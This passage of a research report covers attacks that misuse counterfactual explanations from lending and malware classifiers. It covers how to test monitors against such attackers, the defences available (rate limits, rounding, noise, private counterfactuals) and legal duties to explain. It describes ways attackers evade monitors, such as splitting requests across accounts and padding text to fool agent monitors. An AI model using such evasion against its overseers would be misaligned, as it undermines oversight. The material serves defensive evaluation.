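A slightly inaccurate attribution may still be useful to an honest applicant, but adding a little noise to the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) can turn it into advice that leads to another refusal. The service could instead return fewer alternatives or a counterfactual further past the boundary, and the payoffs would have to include the burden on honest applicants.

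In the game, a user who stops asking and attacks reveals that they are malicious. In lending, an honest applicant also stops asking after receiving a counterfactual, and then applies again. The lender may not learn who lied until a loan goes unpaid. Some applicants decide to lie only after seeing the advice, so they have no fixed type at the start. An attacker with ten accounts would play ten separate games unless the system linked the accounts.

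*A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the game that covers attacks in general. It assumes that honest users never send suspicious queries, although those seeking recourse often do.

### Building realistic honest traffic for a test

Monitors can perform much better in experiments than in use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on intrusion detectors under increasingly strict conditions and found that the detectors performed substantially worse than the published results. No published study appears to have tested a monitor on requests for counterfactuals under realistic conditions, so the protocol below combines recommendations from related fields.

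The test first needs honest clients who ask more than once. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) provides an open-source simulation that could generate them. It starts with 100 applicants and offers 10 loans, or another scarce benefit, in each round. The 10 applicants with the highest scores succeed and leave, and the others receive advice. Some follow it exactly, some do more or less than it recommends, and some do nothing. They then compete again, against new applicants as well as each other.

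If 10 new people arrive in each round, 90 people receive advice each time. Over 50 rounds, 590 people receive 4,500 explanations, or between seven and eight each on average. Many ask again because the score needed for success has risen since they received their advice. In some settings, almost none of the people who reached the score needed in the previous round succeeded. A monitor that treats repeated requests as suspicious could therefore raise many false alarms.

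The simulation uses only two artificial features and a simple classifier, so an operator would have to replace them with its own. The operator should also vary the time between applications. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon and Radanović, 2025) presents a method for generating advice that should stay valid for a set period, so that people have time to follow it before reapplying. Such advice might lead to fewer repeated requests.

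The traffic should also include brokers, auditors and clients who resubmit a counterfactual to check it. Ho and colleagues recommend pairing each attack with a harmless case that looks similar. For a malware scanner, the pair could be a malware writer and an honest developer who ask about the same series of edits. If the monitor flags both, it is detecting the edits without distinguishing the attack from honest use.

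### Comparing attackers with and without explanations

The test should include the paired attackers that Oksuz and colleagues recommend, who differ only in whether they receive explanations. The contribution of the explanations is then

M(predictions and explanations) − M(predictions only)

where M is any measure of the attack's success. To judge a monitor, the operator also has to run both attackers without it, since some attacks would fail anyway. Suppose 100 attackers of each kind try to get a false application approved:

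| What the attackers receive | Successes without the monitor | Successes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and counterfactuals | 60 | 30 |
| Predictions only | 20 | 18 |

*Invented figures for illustration.*

With the monitor, 70 of the attackers who receive counterfactuals fail, but 40 of them would have failed without it, so it prevents only 30 attacks. Counterfactuals add 40 successful attacks without the monitor and 12 with it. The monitor has almost no effect on attackers who use predictions alone.

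### Measuring detection and delay

The operator should fix the threshold before the test and report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. For membership inference, Oksuz and colleagues recommend a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and, if there is enough data, 0.1 per cent or lower. Given the base-rate example, the same levels seem suitable for a monitor. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the detection and false-positive rates must come from the same detector, threshold and test data, because a detector can lower its false-positive rate by missing more attacks.

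Many studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on ordinary and difficult sessions had an AUC of 0.879, but with the original mix of harmless sessions and an attack rate of 2 per cent, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

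A detection rate also counts alarms that come too late. PRADA, for example, can't raise an alarm within 100 requests, which were enough to make a useful copy of a model in experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues. The test should therefore record how many explanations the attacker has received by the time of the alarm, counting each counterfactual separately if the service returns several. For model extraction, the operator can also train a surrogate on the answers received by then and measure its fidelity.

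For direct evasion, the deadline is the moment when the false application succeeds. Ho and colleagues define the decision margin as the time between the intervention and that moment. If the alarm comes at three and the lender pays out the loan at five, the margin is two hours. If the lender pays out automatically within a minute, an alarm that an analyst must review will usually come too late.

### Linked accounts and informed attackers

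The operator should repeat each attack with the requests divided among, say, 1, 10 and 100 accounts, and count results per attacker as well as per account. If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of an attacker's 100 accounts, and the accounts are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.4 per cent. But on average the monitor flags only five accounts, and if the operator can't link these to the others, the attacker keeps 95 per cent of the answers. The test should also include honest accounts that share an address or payment card, such as a family's, to measure how often the linking method makes mistakes.

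Some of the simulated attackers should know how the monitor works. Of the 11 evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, only one included attackers who adapted to the detector. In their own experiment, lengthening the attacker-controlled text cut one detector's detection rate from 77 to 3 per cent, though they did not check whether the lengthened attacks would still have worked. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found weaknesses in several stateful defences that had been presented as completely robust.

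An operator can test the monitor against attackers who know nothing about it, attackers who know its method but not its threshold, and attackers who know both. The monitor should stay fixed while the attackers adapt, and any improved version needs a new round of attacks.

### What to report

Oksuz and colleagues give a list of ten things that studies of attacks using explanations should report. The list also suits a test of a monitor, as in this example for the lender:

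| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the attack threatens and what it produces | Correct loan decisions; an approved false application |
| What the attacker knows about the model, apart from its answers | That the boundary is a straight line, but not the weights |
| The explanation and how the attacker obtains it | One nearest counterfactual per request, directly from the service |
| Whether the client, data subject and adversary are the same | The same person in half of the tests, a dishonest broker in the others |
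| The attacker's other data | 500 real applications from the same region |
| Outside requests and internal runs of the model | 20 requests, each causing 300 runs |
| A comparison without explanations | The same attacker with predictions only |
| Measures suited to the attack | Share of false applications approved |
| Differences between groups and models | Separate results for employees and the self-employed |
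| Defences tested and routes left open | Explanation requests monitored; counterfactuals shared on forums not covered |

The list is for studies of attacks, so it doesn't cover false alarms. A report on a monitor should also include the false-positive rate for each group of honest clients, the assumed share of attackers, and the number of explanations released before the alarm.

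## Responding to an alarm while still owing people an explanation

Even a well-tested monitor may flag more honest clients than attackers, so the operator needs responses that are acceptable even when the client is honest. If the classifier makes decisions about people, the law may also entitle a flagged client to an explanation. The responses below are ordered from mildest to strongest, and the law restricts the stronger ones most.

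### Reviewing the client and asking for proof

The mildest response is to log the alarm and have an analyst examine the client's history while the service keeps answering. Honest clients notice nothing, although the operator now holds more data about them. Review comes too late to stop an attacker who needs only one counterfactual. It helps mainly against model extraction, because the analyst may be able to link the attacker's accounts before the surrogate model is finished.

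The next step is to ask for proof. Proof of identity hinders attackers who split their requests across many accounts, and providing it takes most honest people a few minutes. Proof of the changed facts hinders false reports. The lender can ask for it when the applicant at (3, 2) reapplies with (3.96, 3.28), so nobody has to go without an explanation in the meantime. This requirement is hardest on people whose income is real but poorly documented. Neither kind of proof stops a malware writer who has actually edited the file.

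### Slowing a client down

The more explanations an extraction attack needs, the longer a limit on explanations delays it. With a limit of 20 a day per account, collecting the 1,000 counterfactuals that produced good copies in the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues would take 50 days with one account, but only 5 with ten. A borrower who asks three or four times never reaches the limit. A broker who needs 100 explanations in a morning would not get the last of them until the fifth day, unless the operator grants a higher limit in return for stronger identity checks.

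The limit has no effect on direct evasion, or on the recovery of a linear model from a single exact answer.

### Returning fewer or coarser counterfactuals

A service that normally offers several counterfactuals can give a flagged client only one. This slows extraction, since surrogate models improve with the number of counterfactuals per query. However, the one counterfactual may require an honest applicant to change something they cannot. The service can reduce this problem by first asking the client which features are fixed.

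The service can also round its answers. If the lender rounds both numbers up to the next whole number, (3.96, 3.28) becomes (4, 4), which scores 0.6 and is still approved. The honest applicant must then move 2.24 units instead of 1.6. An attacker who mistakes (4, 4) for the exact nearest counterfactual would conclude that b counts twice as much as a, when b counts only a third more.

Rounding does little against a false application. The applicant has to tell a bigger lie, but (4, 4) is further past the boundary, so a small error is less likely to make the application fail. An attacker can also undo the rounding with ordinary prediction requests. Seven midpoint tests between (3, 2) and (4, 4) locate the boundary to within 1 per cent of the distance between them. A stateful monitor can detect this series of similar requests if it watches the prediction service too.

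### Adding noise

Random changes to a counterfactual make it a worse guide to the classifier's decision boundary. When Kuppa and Le-Khac tested this defence against model extraction, the surrogate model's accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent without the defence to 18.2 per cent under the strongest transformation they tried.

This is one small test, and the lower figure is less reassuring for a classifier with two classes than for one with many. With only two classes, a surrogate that is right 18.2 per cent of the time does far worse than guessing. An attacker who checked it against a few ordinary predictions could notice this, reverse all its answers and be right 81.8 per cent of the time.

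Noise also misleads honest users. Suppose the lender adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number in (3.96, 3.28). The score then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so half of the applicants who follow the advice exactly will be refused again. To reduce that share to one in twenty, the lender would have to aim for a score of 0.82, which makes the applicant's step about 50% longer.

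An altered counterfactual that gives wrong advice hurts an honest applicant more than a liar, because the honest applicant may spend a year saving before discovering the error, while the liar only has to submit another form. The lender can avoid this by checking each altered counterfactual and discarding any that describes an application it would refuse.

An attacker may also reduce the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging 25 independent answers leaves a fifth of the noise. The service should therefore store each answer and reuse it, as with watermarked answers.

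### Differentially private counterfactuals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence a result. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding someone's record can raise the probability of a result from 20 per cent to at most 22.1 per cent. With ε = 3, it could raise a probability of 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

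The privacy guarantee protects the people in the training data, not the decision boundary. If the lender had chosen its formula without using anyone's data, its exact counterfactuals would be perfectly private, yet one of them would still reveal the whole rule. Any protection against extraction therefore has to come from how the noise changes the counterfactuals, and only an experiment can measure that protection.

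Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) ran such an experiment in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*. Their service produces counterfactuals with a neural network called a generator. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real records, which pushes the generator towards realistic answers. To make the generator private, the researchers limited how much each record could affect a training update and added noise to the updates. Because the noise is built into the generator, an attacker can't average it away by repeating a request.

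The simulated attacker knew nothing about the training data and sent up to 1,000 random inputs. The surrogate learned to imitate the classifier's probabilities as well as its decisions, a technique called knowledge distillation. On a dataset about borrowers in financial distress, the surrogate's fidelity after 50 to 200 queries was 83 to 87 per cent with ordinary counterfactuals and 60 to 75 per cent with private ones. Over the full range of queries, private counterfactuals helped the attacker little, and on the housing data they left the attacker worse off than having no counterfactuals.

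| Dataset | Private counterfactuals | No counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in financial distress | 60–83% | 57–79% |
| Credit card fraud | 63–82% | 60–81% |
| California house prices | 59–68% | 59–75% |

*Fidelity of surrogates trained by knowledge distillation, from the fewest queries to the most, in the experiments by Ezzeddine and colleagues.*

These percentages are useful for comparing the attacks but are a poor measure of how good the copies were. Only 492 of the 284,807 card transactions were fraudulent, so a copy that labelled everything legitimate would agree with a good classifier on more than 99 per cent of real transactions.

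The explanations became worse in two ways. On the borrower data, ordinary counterfactuals raised the probability of the desired decision by 0.24 on average, and private ones by 0.12. On the fraud data the gain fell from 0.70 to 0.45, though on the housing data it rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.68. An autoencoder trained on real records also reconstructed the private counterfactuals less accurately on the borrower data, where its error rose from 8.6 to 15.7, about the same as for the attacker's random inputs.

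The private counterfactuals also changed the inputs less, which is normally an advantage, but not if the change is too small to reverse the decision. The published measures don't include how many counterfactuals reversed it.

Ezzeddine and colleagues think random inputs should receive unrealistic counterfactuals, because realistic ones would reveal what the training data look like. But they measured quality only on random inputs, whereas an honest applicant submits a real record. They also report how much noise they added, but not the resulting ε. The classifier and the discriminator appear to have learned from the same records without noise, and both influence the generator, so the formal privacy guarantee may not cover everything the counterfactuals reveal.

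### Limiting explanations by risk or by role

An operator can also set a maximum privacy risk for each explanation. Azam, Loukas and Panaousis propose this in *Balancing Explainability Strength and Privacy in Counterfactual Explanations for Insider Threat Detection*, for systems that detect possible data theft by employees. The counterfactuals show an analyst which changes in an employee's behaviour, such as fewer visits to cloud storage outside working hours, would have led to a benign classification. But they could also expose unusual facts about the employee to an outside investigator or auditor.

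The method gives each counterfactual a leakage score between 0 and 1, based on how large its changes are compared with the normal variation among employees. For two independent features,

leakage = 1 − e^(−D²/2)

where D² is the sum of the squared changes, each divided by its feature's standard deviation. The operator sets a cap of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, and the method adds noise to counterfactuals that exceed it. In a test on simulated records of 30 employees, the average score was 0.25 for the method of Wachter and colleagues and 0.05 for the new one. A measure of how closely the counterfactuals followed the decision boundary fell only from 0.94 to 0.90.

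These results are doubtful because the published calculations contradict the definition. In the paper's example, D² is 5.06 and the reported leakage is 0.04, just under the strictest cap, but the formula gives 0.92. Independent noise also makes a change longer on average, so it should raise the score instead of lowering it.

If the lender applied the formula as written, the cap would deny advice to the weakest applicants but still allow it for a liar just below the boundary. With standard deviations of 1 for a and 2 for b, the counterfactual (3.96, 3.28) has a leakage score of 0.49, and even the least unusual route from (3, 2) to approval has a score of 0.35. To receive a counterfactual, an applicant would have to fall short by less than about 1.1 points under the loosest cap, or about 0.5 points under the strictest.

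Azam and colleagues measure the disclosure of personal data, not evasion or copying, and they apply the same caps to every recipient. An operator could instead set limits by role, giving exact counterfactuals to its own analysts and rounded ones to outside clients. That would hinder outside attackers with little inconvenience to the analysts, but it would not hinder an attacker who works for the operator.

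### Refusing explanations and closing accounts

Refusing to give a client more answers hinders extraction that is still under way. It has no effect on answers already given, and an attacker will learn from it that they have been detected. An honest applicant who loses access to advice may start testing values through the prediction service, and will then look even more like an attacker.

The operator can reduce this harm by refusing particular kinds of request instead of particular clients. The lender could explain only real applications that it has refused, once each. This would rule out the invented inputs in the experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues, and also the second request in DualCF, which is about an approved input. Every refused applicant would still get an explanation, but that includes applicants who plan to lie. People who want to explore their options before applying would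 lose access, as would auditors, though auditors could use a separate, supervised service.

Closing the account is the strongest response. It forces an attacker to obtain another one, which is hard only if the service verifies identities. An honest borrower who loses an account may also lose access to credit, so an operator should not close accounts based on an alarm alone.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

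The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

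In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The credit agency told her little about how it had reached this result, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

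The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

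A counterfactual can therefore satisfy the GDPR, but the Court did not require one, let alone the nearest one or several. A rounded answer such as (4, 4) seems compatible with the judgment because the lender would approve it. Adding noise is riskier because the lender might refuse the altered counterfactual, and the explanation would then no longer describe the rule the lender applied.

A company also cannot withhold an explanation merely by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found an Austrian law incompatible with this case-by-case assessment because it excluded access to trade secrets as a general rule.

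Suspicion alone is also a weak ground for refusal. The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse "excessive" requests, but it must prove that they are excessive. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2026 that even a first request can be excessive if its sole purpose is to obtain compensation for an alleged breach. The German company in that case argued that the man who made the request routinely signed up for newsletters, requested his data and then claimed damages.

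A lender might argue by analogy that a request made only to prepare a fraud is abusive too. It would need evidence of that purpose, and a monitor's score provides little. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The GDPR allows several milder responses. An organisation with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity can ask for more information. It normally has one month to answer, so it can slow a client down without missing the deadline. The right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the organisation processed, so a client who submits 1,000 invented applicants has no right to 1,000 explanations.

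An automated response to an alarm may itself fall under Article 22. If a monitor automatically closes a borrower's account and this significantly affects them, they may be entitled to human review and to an explanation of the alarm. An attacker could use that explanation to evade the monitor. Having an analyst decide whether to close the account reduces this problem and protects honest borrowers from false alarms.

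### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. As quoted in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), it covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision need not be fully automated, so the article also covers a loan officer's decision based on a credit score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

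Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, even though an amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. However, the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general date. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also justify the delay only for those three sections, citing late standards and national authorities that were not yet in place.

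As worded, Article 86 already applies. A lender could object that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The better reading is probably that Article 86 can refer to the list in Annex III before the other obligations apply, but a lender that relies on either reading takes a legal risk.

Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, and the main elements of a decision could be the two or three factors that counted most. Article 86 also has no exception for suspected misuse, although other EU or national laws may restrict the right. Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, so a lender's fraud detector may fall outside Article 86 even when its credit model is covered.

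### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit has 30 days from receiving a completed application to either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

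The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One of the methods it describes for choosing reasons compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. In the running example, the applicant at (3, 2) is 1.2 points below the average applicant on a and 1.6 below on b, so b would come first. SHAP gave the same figures.

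An American notice therefore resembles a feature attribution more than a counterfactual. The lender can name the factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, or what value would have been enough. An attacker learns which entries to falsify but not by how much. An honest applicant doesn't learn the amount either, and may save for a year without knowing whether that will be enough.

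Regulation B has no general exception for applicants whom the lender suspects of lying. It lets the lender ask for missing information, and the sample notice lists inability to verify income as a reason for refusal. So a lender that doubts a reported income can ask for evidence, refuse credit if none arrives, and give that as the reason.

### Why malware scanning is different

A malware scanner usually makes decisions about files, not people, so these rights seldom apply. Malware detection is not listed in Annex III. An app store that removes a developer's program may owe the developer a statement of reasons under other rules, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, but it need not list the edits that would have got the program accepted.

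The developer of a harmless program also needs a counterfactual less than a refused borrower does, because the program should have passed as it was, whereas the borrower may have to change something before the lender should approve the loan. If the developer appeals, an analyst can run the program and correct the mistake without telling anyone how to disguise a harmful file. The appeal delays the developer, which can be a serious problem on the day of a release.

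A scanner's operator can therefore withhold counterfactuals from everyone without first identifying the attackers. A lender can withhold only the detail that goes beyond its legal duty, so it has to rely more on checking the facts afterwards.

### The dispute over restricting explanations

The argument for restricting counterfactuals is that they greatly reduce an attacker's work. On the borrower data, the surrogates of Ezzeddine and colleagues reached 80 per cent fidelity with about 50 counterfactuals, compared with more than 1,000 queries without them. A monitor has far more opportunity to detect an attacker who must send that many queries. In a review of 57 studies, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) also warn that misuse of counterfactuals can have undesirable consequences in critical fields. Where a single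 evasion can do great damage, as with malware, delaying attackers even slightly may matter more than the convenience of honest users.

Opponents of secrecy can reply that, in the same figures, attackers still succeed without explanations, only more slowly. Cutpurse showed that withholding LIME's explanations gives little protection against an attacker with suitable data. Someone planning to lie can also copy a successful profile from a forum or pay a broker for advice. Honest applicants can do the same, but it is easier for those with money and contacts, so secrecy does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask.

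Secrecy also hides the operator's mistakes. CK won a court decision ordering an explanation in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. Meanwhile, she could not tell why the agency had judged her unable to pay €10 a month when its information suggested she had good credit. If a lender could withhold reasons whenever its monitor raised an alarm, some honest applicants would be in the same position, unable to show that the alarm was false.

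How far an operator should restrict explanations depends on what else an attacker can use. If predictions remain unlimited, withholding counterfactuals mostly harms honest users, because an attacker can search for the decision boundary by querying the classifier. If the operator also limits and monitors predictions, the extra queries needed for that search become a real obstacle. For credit, the arguments favour giving one truthful, somewhat rounded counterfactual for each refused application and checking any changed facts before the lender pays out. These checks won't catch applicants who lie about something the lender cannot verify.
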